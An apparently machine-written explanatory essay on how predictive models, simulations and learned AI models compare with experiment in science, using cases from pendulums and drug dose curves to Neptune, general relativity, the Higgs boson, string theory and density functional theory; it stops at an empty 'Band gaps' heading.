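# Predictive models and experiment in scientific discovery

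## What do predictive models do in science, and what do experiments do?

A predictive model is any theory, simulation or trained computer program that makes a definite prediction about something not yet measured. An experiment is a deliberate intervention on a physical system to see what happens. Nearly all sciences use both, but in very different proportions. Astronomers calculated where Neptune should be before anyone recognised it through a telescope, and physicists predicted the Higgs boson almost half a century before they detected it. Medical researchers still find out whether a drug helps patients mainly by giving it to some patients and not to others. In recent years, programs trained on large datasets have begun to predict some results that once required laboratory work, and scientists disagree about how far this can go.

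### Basic terms

A theory is a set of general laws meant to hold for many systems. Newton's laws of motion, for example, cover a pendulum, a falling stone and the Moon. A model represents one particular system and usually leaves things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with a pendulum. Someone who assumes that the bob is a single point and the string has no mass is reasoning about an imaginary object, the ideal pendulum, which stands in for the real one. Giving a real pendulum's period as roughly two seconds, by contrast, is an inexact description of the real object.

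Newton's laws, applied to the ideal pendulum, give the time T of one swing from side to side:

T = π√(l/g)

Here l is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a string one metre long and g = 9.81 metres per second squared, T is 1.003 seconds. The formula is exact only for infinitely small swings, and on a real pendulum air resistance and the weight of the string also change the result a little. *Pendulum*, an article in the *American Journal of Physics*, works through the corrections for these effects and describes a simple laboratory experiment that determined g to four significant figures.

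No formula this short exists for wide swings, but physicists can use a simulation, a computer program that calculates step by step how a modelled system would behave. The program starts from the pendulum's angle and speed at one moment, calculates how gravity changes the speed over the next small fraction of a second, moves the pendulum to its new angle, and repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* separates the question of whether a program's output comes close to the true solution of the equations from the question of whether the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. A program can solve its equations perfectly and still describe a real pendulum badly if, for example, the equations leave out friction and the simulated pendulum never stops swinging. Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation's output can count as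 evidence, as an experiment's result does.

A learned model gets its parameters from many past examples instead of from stated laws. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on one-second stretches of simulated pendulum motion, then had it generate its own. The generated motion closely followed the true motion. But an ideal pendulum's energy never changes, and the energy of the generated motion varied 36,000 times as much as in the original simulation. The ratio is so large because the energy in the original hardly varied. The variation in the generated motion was small, about 0.02 on a scale where the energies of the different swings span about 14. It still arose within a single second, despite a correction that pushed each step back towards the right energy, and such errors accumulate as a prediction gets longer.

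Real pendulums are harder to predict, especially the double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first and tiny differences at the start soon grow large. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) compared four learned models on measurements of an actual device. Their predictions stayed close to the true motion for 1.5 to 1.75 seconds on average. The best model had the form of the laws of mechanics, including friction, built into it. The worst had no such structure, and a few of its predictions became unstable in ways that are impossible for a real pendulum.

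A learned model can also predict very accurately without containing anything like a theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions scored above 0.9999 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to give the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search instead returned a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

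The network's design was partly at fault. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of network continuous coordinates instead of thousands of separate bins, added noise to the training data, and varied how many past positions it received. When it received many past positions, the network fitted ellipses, much as Kepler had. When it received only the most recent ones, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. So a learned model can arrive at something like a law, though in this case people who already knew the law chose the design.

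Some measurements are observations, meaning that the investigator has not altered the system. For example, the young Galileo is traditionally said to have watched a lamp swing in the cathedral at Pisa and discovered that a pendulum keeps a constant period. Lenzen and Multhauf, in *Development of Gravity Pendulums in the 19th Century*, also describe a later experiment in which Galileo lifted a heavy ball on a cord to a chosen height and let go. The ball climbed to the same height on the other side, as his laws of falling bodies required. Because Galileo had set the starting height himself, he could tell what effect it had.

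### Proposing, deriving and testing

Getting from a puzzle to an established result involves three tasks: proposing a hypothesis, working out what it implies, and finding out whether it is true. Lenzen and Multhauf recount how determining the shape of the Earth took all three. In 1672 Jean Richer took a pendulum clock that kept accurate time in Paris to Cayenne, near the equator, where it lost 2 minutes and 28 seconds a day. By the pendulum formula, gravity was about a third of one per cent weaker there than in Paris. Christiaan Huygens proposed that the Earth's rotation caused the difference. Newton calculated that if the Earth were a spinning fluid globe, it would bulge at the equator, with its equatorial and polar diameters in the ratio 230 to 229. He also tabulated how long a degree of latitude should be at different latitudes from the equator to the pole.

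The astronomers Giovanni-Domenico and Jacques Cassini, father and son, had measured degrees of latitude in France, and their results indicated that the Earth was stretched at the poles, contrary to Newton's theory. The Paris Academy of Sciences rejected the theory on that ground. It then sent expeditions to Peru in 1735 and Lapland in 1736, which found that the northern degree was longer, as Newton had calculated.

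A predictive model can do the first two jobs without any new measurements. Newton's table is an example of the second. BACON, a 1981 program that searched tables of numbers for regularities, did the first when it recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that such programs could not determine for themselves which data were relevant or what form of law to look for. The third job requires new measurements, because a calculation can show that a hypothesis contradicts itself or existing measurements, but not that a hypothesis which passes both checks is true.

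Philosophers draw a related distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone conceives an idea, and the context of justification, in which scientists assess it. Hans Reichenbach introduced these terms in the 1930s. Karl Popper argued in the same decade that how a person arrives at an idea is a matter for psychology, and that the logic of science concerns only how ideas are tested. William Whewell, writing in 1840, had used "discovery" more broadly to include the "happy thought", the work of developing it until it connected the known facts, and its verification, so an untested idea was not yet a discovery. People still use the word both ways. A report that a program has "discovered" a drug may mean that trials showed the drug works, or only that the program proposed a molecule.

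Discoveries also differ in whether theory or observation comes first, a distinction of the historian Thomas Kuhn's that Duerr and Mills (2023) describe in *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*. Scientists looked for the neutrino, radio waves and the elements that filled gaps in the periodic table because theory had predicted them. They found X-rays and Uranus without such a prediction, and several astronomers had recorded Uranus before Anders Lexell identified it as a planet. Kuhn thought that unexpected findings change science more, because they can force scientists to rebuild their theories. If he was right, better models cannot fully replace observation, since no theory current in 1895 would have led anyone to search for X-rays.

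### Calibration, validation and extrapolation

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits known measurements. For example, one can time a pendulum of known length and solve the pendulum formula for g, the acceleration due to gravity. A good fit after calibration is weak evidence for the model, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. Validation means checking the model against measurements that were not used to build it, for instance by predicting the period of a pendulum twice as long and then timing it.

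How far validation reaches depends on where the measurements lie, as a drug example shows. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative efficacy and safety of GLP-1 receptor agonists for weight reduction*, pooled 55 trials of obesity drugs and fitted curves to the results. For the drug orforglipron, their formula for the greatest weight loss beyond that on placebo, at a dose of D milligrams, is

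14.7 × D / (14.6 + D) kilograms.

Suppose this formula is true, and a researcher who does not know it measures the weight loss without error at each whole milligram from 1 to 10. The researcher then fits first a straight line and then a parabola to the ten results.

| Dose | Assumed true loss (kg) | Straight line (kg) | Parabola (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 0.94 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| 7.5 mg | 4.99 | 4.90 | 5.02 |
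| 10 mg | 5.98 | 6.28 | 5.94 |
| 100 mg | 12.8 | 55.9 | −192 |

Using the fits at 7.5 mg, a dose the researcher never measured, is interpolation, because 7.5 mg lies between measured doses. Both fits come within a tenth of a kilogram there. Using them at 100 mg is extrapolation, the use of a model on cases unlike those it was built or tested on. A close fit inside the measured range does not show that a model will be accurate outside it. At 100 mg, the straight line gives a loss of 56 kg, more than half the body weight of a typical trial participant. The parabola fits the ten measurements much better than the line does, but it gives a *gain* of 192 kg.

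The assumed curve levels off, and *Model‐Based Network Meta‐Analysis* gives the physiological reason for using that shape: the drug saturates the body's receptors. A researcher who knew this mechanism, and therefore the shape, could have recovered the whole curve from the ten low doses, because the data in this example contain no error.

Predictions from a fitted curve can be much less certain outside the range of the data. In *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 249 children either a placebo or one of three doses of nalmefene, the highest 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, and fitted a curve that levels off. The estimated dose that halves the coughing was within the tested range, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.036 to 0.096 micrograms per kilogram. The estimated dose that prevents 95% of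 the coughing was above the highest dose tested, and its interval ran from 0.114 to 1.948, a seventeenfold spread. A curve fitted to low doses also can't reveal a harm that begins only at high ones.

Extrapolating from high doses to low ones can also underestimate risk. In *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981) gave mice a carcinogen followed by a tumour-promoting treatment, and found that cutting the carcinogen dose thirtyfold reduced the effect only threefold. Toxicologists have often treated a straight line from the effects of high doses down to zero as a cautious estimate of risk, but here it would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more.

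Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) point out in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ outside the measured range, so choosing among them requires a further assumption. They proved that networks built from certain standard S-shaped units settle to a constant beyond the range of their training data, whatever the real system does. In their tests, such a network did well on a curve that levels off and badly on a sine wave. Physical laws provide a better-founded assumption. The equations of fluid flow apply to both smooth and turbulent flow, while a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence very poorly.

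### Four conditions

Every model depends on past measurements. The g in the pendulum formula came from timing real pendulums. Climate simulations contain fitted numbers for processes such as cloud formation, which are too small in scale to calculate directly. A learned model gets nearly all its content from past data. Even a first-principles calculation, which starts from basic physical laws and isn't fitted to data on the system in question, uses measured constants. So the useful question about a prediction is whether it needs a new measurement. Richer's clock, once adjusted in Paris, would have kept good time in any town nearby. In Cayenne it ran slow, and nobody could have calculated the correction beforehand because nobody yet knew how gravity varied over the Earth. After Newton's theory had passed its test, anyone could calculate most of the correction for a new latitude without going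 there.

How often scientists can do without a new measurement depends on what they know and what they can compute. To predict the result from the laws that govern the system, they must know those laws, as they do for a pendulum but not for most of what a drug does in the body. They must also be able to compute what the laws imply, which is easy for one pendulum but may be infeasible for a large number of interacting particles. If they don't know the laws or the computation would take too long, they need data from past cases close enough to the new one that the prediction is an interpolation.

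The last condition is whether the question concerns an intervention. Newton's laws hold whether or not somebody intervenes in a system, so they can answer questions about both cases. Records of an unaltered system may not show what an intervention would do. For example, people who take a drug may be healthier than people who do not because they were healthier to begin with, and more records of the same sort will not show what would happen if doctors gave the drug to everyone. Medicine therefore relies on randomised trials, experiments in which chance decides who receives which treatment.

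## When has theory led the way in physics, and when has it failed?

Physicists often know the laws that govern a system and can compute what follows from them, so they have predicted an unusually large number of things before anyone saw them, including Neptune and the Higgs boson. But they have also predicted a planet that does not exist and a family of particles that no collider has produced. One of the biggest surprises in physics in the 1980s was a laboratory discovery that no theory had predicted.

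### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and within a few decades astronomers could no longer explain its orbit. Tables that fitted the observations since 1781 did not fit 17 earlier sightings, and they soon failed to fit new observations too. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, lists the explanations astronomers considered: mistakes in the old observations, a collision with a comet, a medium in space that slowed Uranus down, a massive moon, a law of gravity that changed far from the Sun, and an unseen planet. The data ruled out the first four. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, never doubted Newton's law of gravity, so the only explanation left for him was an unseen planet.

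Astronomers normally calculated the positions of the planets from their masses and orbits. Le Verrier had to work backwards, from small discrepancies in the position of Uranus to the body that caused them. In a simplified modern version, the problem has seven unknowns: the new planet's mass, its period, the date on which it passed Uranus, and four numbers that describe how Uranus would move if nothing disturbed it. A heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one nearby. Le Verrier started with a distance from the Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets that does not follow from Newton's theory.

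Le Verrier's letter predicting Neptune's position reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found a star that was not on it. By the next night the star had moved. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) gives its observed longitude as 327°24′ and Le Verrier's prediction as 326°32′. The predicted position was off by 52 arcminutes, less than twice the width of the full Moon, but the predicted orbit was badly wrong.

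| | Le Verrier's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.15 | 30.11 |
| Eccentricity (circle = 0) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Period in years | 217.4 | 164.8 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 0.00011 | 0.00005 |

Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, called the discovery of Neptune "a happy accident". Krajnović disagrees. Le Verrier's elongated orbit came closest to the true one in the years around the discovery, because he had to fit the period when Uranus and Neptune were near each other and the disturbance was greatest. His errors in mass and distance also partly cancelled. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) points out that the disturbance of Uranus depends mainly on the new planet's mass divided by the square of its distance. Le Verrier's mass was more than twice the true one, but that ratio was only about one and a half times the true value. Galle needed only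 the planet's direction to find it, and the data constrained that well even though they constrained the orbit poorly.

Astronomers without a good prediction saw Neptune but did not recognize it as a planet. Jérôme Lalande recorded it as a star in 1795. James Challis, in Cambridge, recorded it twice in August 1846 while searching for it, but failed to notice that it had moved. John Couch Adams had made a calculation similar to Le Verrier's and was supplying Challis with positions, but these ranged over some 20 degrees.

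Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves forward. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this motion, but in 1859 Le Verrier found a remainder that it did not explain. The modern value of this remainder is 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). He proposed another planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing the planet, and newspapers named it Vulcan, but later searches never confirmed it. Le Verrier had been right to keep the law of gravity and add a planet to explain the motion of Uranus, but Mercury's motion required a change to the law. He could not have learned this from his calculations alone, because in both cases they assumed that the law was correct.

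### General relativity

Albert Einstein supplied the new law in November 1915. According to his general theory of relativity, a planet's orbit turns on each revolution by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the planet's mean distance from the Sun and e the eccentricity of its orbit. For Mercury the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 revolutions it completes in a century. Scientists had already measured all five quantities for other purposes, so Einstein could not have adjusted the formula to get this result.

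The theory also implies that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 4GM/(c²R), or 1.75 arcseconds, where R is the Sun's radius. Newton's theory gives half as much if gravity attracts light as it attracts matter, and so did an earlier, unfinished version of Einstein's theory. Brush (2010), in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, describes how a German expedition travelled to the Crimea to test that smaller figure at the eclipse of August 1914. War broke out three weeks before the eclipse, and the Russians arrested the astronomers. An accurate measurement would have been twice Einstein's prediction. He doubled the prediction in 1915, before anyone had managed to measure the bending.

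British astronomers did so in May 1919, from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe off West Africa. They photographed stars close to the eclipsed Sun and compared their positions with those in night photographs of the same stars. *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020) gives the deflection as 1.98 ± 0.18 arcseconds from the better telescope at Sobral and 1.61 ± 0.45 from Príncipe, with the errors converted to standard deviations. The Sobral figure is about six standard deviations from the Newtonian value and little more than one from Einstein's. The Príncipe figure came from only two good plates and could not by itself rule out the Newtonian value.

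A second telescope at Sobral had produced distorted images. They gave either 0.93 or 1.52 arcseconds, depending on what had caused the distortion, and the astronomers set them aside. Because Arthur Eddington, who led the Príncipe party, was already an enthusiast for relativity, some later writers suspected him of picking the data that suited him. But a study of the surviving letters and data sheets concludes that the Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, and his staff at Greenwich made the decision while Eddington was in Cambridge (*Not Only Because of Theory* (2007)).

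*The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) says that Dyson was sceptical of the theory. *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) reports that the rejected Sobral plates gave 1.55 ± 0.34 arcseconds when astronomers re-measured them with modern equipment in 1979. This agrees with Einstein's value. American astronomers had already confirmed the result independently at an eclipse in Australia in 1922.

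### The positron and the Higgs boson

In 1928 Paul Dirac wrote an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with special relativity. In relativity a particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m obey E² = p²c² + m²c⁴, so every momentum allows both a positive and a negative energy. Physicists before quantum theory could ignore the negative solutions, but Dirac could not, because in quantum theory an electron can jump from a positive-energy state to a negative-energy one. He worked out that a gap among the negative-energy states would behave like a particle with positive charge, and at first he suggested that this particle was the proton. But the gap had to have the same mass as an electron, and a proton is about 1,836 times heavier, so in 1931 he proposed a new particle instead.

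Carl Anderson found the positron in 1932, when he photographed the tracks of cosmic rays in a magnetic field and saw that one light particle had curved the opposite way from an electron. Dirac's theory had already predicted the positron, but Anderson was not looking for it, so the theory did not guide his experiment.

The prediction of the Higgs boson guided experiments for decades. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other theorists independently showed how the particles that carry a force could have mass without spoiling the symmetry of the equations that describe them. The mechanism implied an additional particle but did not fix its mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range of masses. They had a strong reason to expect something, because without the Higgs boson or a substitute, the calculated probability of certain collisions rises above 1, an impossible value, at energies of roughly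 1,000 GeV. (Physicists also use this unit for mass; a proton's is a little under 1 GeV.) The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could explore those energies. On 4 July 2012 its two largest teams, ATLAS and CMS, announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV.

### Supersymmetry and superconductors

Many theorists expected the same collider to find supersymmetric particles. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known type of particle has a partner. The case for finding these partners at the collider rested on an argument called naturalness. In quantum theory, every particle that interacts with the Higgs boson contributes to its mass. If very heavy unknown particles exist, their contributions should be enormous, and these contributions would have to cancel to many decimal places to leave a mass of only 125 GeV. The contributions of supersymmetric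 partners have the opposite sign and would cancel the others automatically, but only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs boson. Greco (2026) explains in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* that, by this reasoning, the partners of gluons and of the heaviest quarks should be light enough for the collider to produce.

None of the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry has appeared. The CMS team's *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (2026) looked for collisions that left two charged leptons (electrons or their heavier relatives, muons) and large missing momentum, which invisible particles would have carried away. The number of such collisions matched the prediction of the standard model, the established theory of the known particles. In the most favourable cases, the team excluded charginos,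 the partners of the W and Higgs bosons, with masses up to 1,120 GeV, and partners of the leptons up to 700 GeV. The limit for partners of the top quark was only 500 to 540 GeV where the mass differences make them hard to detect. All the limits assume simplified models in which the lightest partner is stable and escapes unseen.

The Large Hadron Collider has found no superpartners, but this does not refute supersymmetry, and probably no collider could. The simplest supersymmetric extension of the standard model adds about a hundred adjustable parameters, and theorists can always make the superpartners heavier. The results do weaken the naturalness argument, because heavier superpartners cancel the other contributions to the Higgs mass less precisely. The Higgs boson was a safer prediction because the existing theory gave impossible answers without it, whereas many theorists merely found a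 world without light superpartners implausible.

CERN switched off the Large Hadron Collider on 29 June 2026 to rebuild it. Its experiments had discovered the Higgs boson and more than 85 hadrons, which are particles made of quarks, but no elementary particle beyond the standard model. Lee (2026) reports disappointment at the lack of "new physics" in *The Large Hadron Collider Is Getting a Major Upgrade*. The rebuilt machine, due to start in 2030, will produce collisions at up to ten times the rate of the original design. The energy of the collisions will hardly increase, so the machine will be better at revealing rare processes than at revealing much heavier particles.

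Experiment overtook theory in the study of superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance below a certain temperature. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained the effect as the result of crystal vibrations binding electrons into pairs. By 1973 the highest known transition temperature was 23 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and many physicists doubted that it could go much above 30. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a copper oxide, a kind of material that few people would have tried. Within a year other groups had reached 93 kelvin in a related compound. Müller had a theoretical hunch about oxides, but no theory had predicted the result, and theorists argued about the mechanism for decades. In another family of materials, however, theorists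 have since predicted superconductivity before experimenters found it. These are hydrogen-rich compounds under extreme pressure.

### What made the successes possible

The solar system is almost isolated. The nearest other star is about 270,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its pull on the planets is negligible. The Sun is about a thousand times as massive as Jupiter, so the planets disturb one another only slightly, and Le Verrier could begin with a simple ellipse and add small corrections. In a copper oxide, vast numbers of electrons repel one another strongly, so a theorist who starts by ignoring the repulsion then has to add a correction as large as the initial estimate.

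Physicists can often treat one scale without knowing much about the others. Le Verrier could ignore the geology of the planets, and particle physicists can calculate the outcome of a collision without knowing how gravity works at the smallest distances. In the naturalness argument, theorists extended this experience to the Higgs boson by assuming that its mass would not depend on an exact balance among effects at far higher energies. If the superpartners are absent, that assumption may fail for the Higgs.

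Symmetry narrows the range of possible theories. Dirac required an equation with the same form for all observers in uniform motion, and very few equations that met this requirement also described the electron. Supersymmetry is also a symmetry, but it is not exact in nature, so theorists have to add parameters that describe how it is broken. The strongest predictions combined a symmetry with very few adjustable parameters, as in Einstein's formula for Mercury's orbit.

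Even when theory led the way, it relied on earlier measurements. Le Verrier used positions of Uranus that went back to 1690. Dirac took the electron's mass and charge from experiment, and theorists shaped the Higgs mechanism into a theory of the weak nuclear force to match what experimenters already knew about radioactive decay. Einstein needed very few data, but they included Mercury's orbit. Other scientists then used further measurements to judge the results. By 1930, according to Brush, most astronomers had accepted general relativity based on Mercury's orbit, two eclipses and apparent shifts in the wavelength of light from the Sun and from a dense star.

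### Does a new fact count for more than an old one?

The bending of starlight was a new fact in 1919, while astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for sixty years. Philosophers call the first kind of success prediction and the second accommodation, and they disagree about whether prediction supports a theory more strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. Karl Popper sided with prediction, largely because of the 1919 eclipse, which could have refuted Einstein. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing was irrelevant. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before the data are in usually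 have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what gives the hypothesis its extra support.

What physicists themselves wrote gives Popper little support. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, found that in the first years after the eclipse most of them counted Mercury and light bending equally, and that over the following decades the experts came to regard Mercury as the stronger evidence. The measurements were more accurate, and the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory. Astronomers had also spent decades trying to explain Mercury's motion in other ways. When the eclipse results came out, by contrast, critics could still suggest that an extended atmosphere around the Sun had bent the light, and it took several years to dispose of such ideas. (An atmosphere dense enough would also have slowed down passing comets.)

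Experts accepted quantum mechanics by about 1927, mainly because it explained puzzles that had defeated earlier theories. A successful prediction can also mislead. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons travel in definite orbits, and derived a formula that predicted small shifts in the spectrum. Friedrich Paschen confirmed the shifts the same year. Within a decade physicists had abandoned Bohr's orbits and derived the same formula from quantum mechanics.

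A theorist who already knows the answer may have tailored the theory to fit it. The philosopher Elie Zahar therefore proposed that an old fact should count as new if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, and he gave Mercury's orbit as an example. The historians John Earman and Clark Glymour then found a 1915 letter suggesting that Einstein did use Mercury's orbit to choose between possible equations. In 1913, he and his friend Michele Besso had already tested an earlier version of the theory against the orbit, and it gave only 18 of the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century.

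How much this matters depends on how much freedom the theorist had. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that the real danger in accommodation is overfitting, in which a model follows accidental features of the data. One standard score for how well a model should predict new data is

log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. If scientists can work out this score for two theories, they gain nothing by also asking which theorist saw the data first. If they cannot, because they don't know how someone arrived at a theory, a successful prediction is useful evidence that the theory is not overfitted. This seems the most convincing account of the dispute, and it explains why Mercury counted for so much. Einstein could choose among a handful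 of equations, but once he had chosen, he had nothing left to adjust.

A drawback of prediction is that the experimenter knows the theorist's result, even though the theorist does not yet know the experimenter's. The physicist Steven Weinberg makes this point in a passage that opens *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (2021). *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) similarly argues that old data are less likely to have been manipulated in the theory's favour. Astronomers who timed Mercury's passages across the Sun before 1859 could not have been aiming at Einstein's number, whereas Eddington knew all three candidate values for the deflection of starlight when he measured his plates.

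### Can a theory earn support before anyone tests it?

String theory describes elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to unite gravity with the other forces. It has no experimental support, yet many physicists have trusted it for decades. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) gives three reasons to trust it to some degree: physicists have searched long and hard for an alternative and found none, earlier theories in the field with similar support tended to pass their tests, and string theory turned out to explain things its inventors had not set out to explain.

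Dawid uses "confirm" as it is used in Bayesian probability, where evidence confirms a theory if it makes the theory any more probable. When a theory T implies an observation E with certainty, the new probability is

P(T given E) = P(T) / [P(T) + P(not T) × P(E given not T)]

For example, if a theory starts with a 10% probability and E had a one in ten chance of occurring if the theory were false, then observing E raises the theory's probability to 53%. String theory does not imply the failure to find alternatives, so Dawid adds an intermediate hypothesis, that only a few possible theories fit what physicists already know. If that is true, a long search is more likely to turn up no alternatives, and the one theory in hand is more likely to be right. The failed search therefore raises the probability of both the hypothesis and the theory.

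He does not claim that this can replace experiment. He thinks that none of the three arguments provides substantial support alone, that two or three together may, and that only strong empirical tests can settle the matter.

Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, agrees that physicists have always used such reasoning to choose what to work on. But to most scientists "confirmed" means reliable, and Rovelli complains that the Bayesian usage let string theorists present a speculation as an established result. Against the claim that string theory has no alternatives, he points to loop quantum gravity, a rival whose supporters consider their own theory the only option because they start from different assumptions. He also applies Dawid's method to the collider results. If finding superpartners would have raised the probability of string theory, then not finding them must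 lower it, and Rovelli thinks the drop is dramatic. The probability should indeed fall, but how far depends on how firmly the theory implied light superpartners, and string theory also allows superpartners far too heavy for the collider to produce.

The track record Dawid appeals to is mixed. Most physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism long before the boson was found in 2012, and they were right. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) objects that general relativity is a less suitable precedent, because Einstein was checking it against Mercury's motion while he built it. Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain that motion but never found, is a worse precedent. In 1860, an astronomer could have used all three of Dawid's arguments to defend keeping Newton's law and attributing Mercury's motion to unseen matter: nobody had a satisfactory alternative, the same approach had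 recently led to the discovery of Neptune, and Newton's theory had explained many things beyond the planetary orbits for which he devised it.

The absence of alternatives also means little unless people have seriously looked for them. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that when physicists say a theory has no alternatives, they usually mean only that it is the best available, and that developing rival theories is a better way to find out how good it is. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Dawid has since replied to critics that the assumptions his argument needs are plausible in a field that has already been successful. This reply helps string theory only if it counts as a continuation of particle physics up to the standard model, and the successes of particle physics in that period all came with a steady supply of new data.

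In *A Theory with No Strings Attached*, an account of the conference where Dawid and his critics met, the physicist Hossenfelder (2018) thinks that physicists' actual criteria for judging theories are mostly social and aesthetic, less philosophical than Dawid supposes, and not guaranteed to self-correct. In the past, data forced theorists to give up mistaken ideas of beauty. But new experiments in fundamental physics now take decades and cost billions, so physicists must rely on theory to decide which ones to build, and a poor choice of theory can delay the measurements that would reveal the mistake.

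## If the basic laws of matter are known, why can we not calculate every material?

In 1929 Paul Dirac remarked that physicists now knew the laws behind all of chemistry, but that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". Those laws, which combine quantum mechanics with the electrical forces between electrons and nuclei, determine which compounds form, what colour they are and whether they conduct electricity. But nobody can still solve the equations exactly for even a speck of copper oxide. Physicists therefore approximate, and someone usually has to make the material to find out whether the approximation was good enough.

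### Why the equations are so hard

A computer can follow 300 billiard balls by storing a position and a velocity for each, and twice as many balls take twice as many numbers. Describing quantum particles takes far more numbers. Suppose each particle has two possible states, like an electron whose spin points up or down. Describing one particle takes two numbers, one for each state. Two particles have four joint states (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and the description must include a number for each because the state of one particle can depend on the other's.

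Each additional particle doubles the count of numbers needed to describe the state, so 300 particles need 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90. The visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a computer that stored one number on each of them could not hold even the starting state. A system of 300 particles is still small, since a single molecule of table sugar has 182 electrons, each with a position as well as a spin.

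### Density functional theory

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that finding a system's lowest energy does not require the full quantum state. The electron density is enough. This is the number of electrons per unit of volume at each point in space, and it depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. A year later Kohn and Lu Sham turned the proof into a practical method, density functional theory (DFT). They replaced the real electrons, which repel one another, with imaginary ones that do not but have the same density. The energy is then

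E = T + V + U + E_xc

Here T is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons, V is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the energy of repulsion within the electron cloud, treated as a smooth charge. The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else, mainly the effects of real electrons avoiding one another. A program starts with a guessed density, calculates how it would act on a single imaginary electron, and solves the equation for each electron separately. It then adds up the new density and repeats the process until the density stops changing.

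The exact formula for the exchange-correlation energy is the same for every molecule and material, but nobody knows it. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, note that users must choose among hundreds of approximations, called functionals. The simplest treats each small region as part of a uniform gas of electrons, whose energy physicists can calculate accurately. Better ones also use the rate at which the electron density changes from point to point. Hybrid functionals add a calculation of part of the energy, which takes more computing time. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) calls the functional the "principal uncontrolled approximation" in practical simulations. A user can refine every other part of the calculation until the answer stops changing,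 but cannot check the functional this way.

Small errors in a calculated energy barrier matter because reaction rates depend on the barrier exponentially. The rate is proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the energy barrier that the molecules must cross and RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about five, and an error of 3 kcal/mol makes it wrong by a factor of about 160. Chemists therefore aim for errors below 1 kcal/mol, but the usual functionals often miss that target.

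### Band gaps

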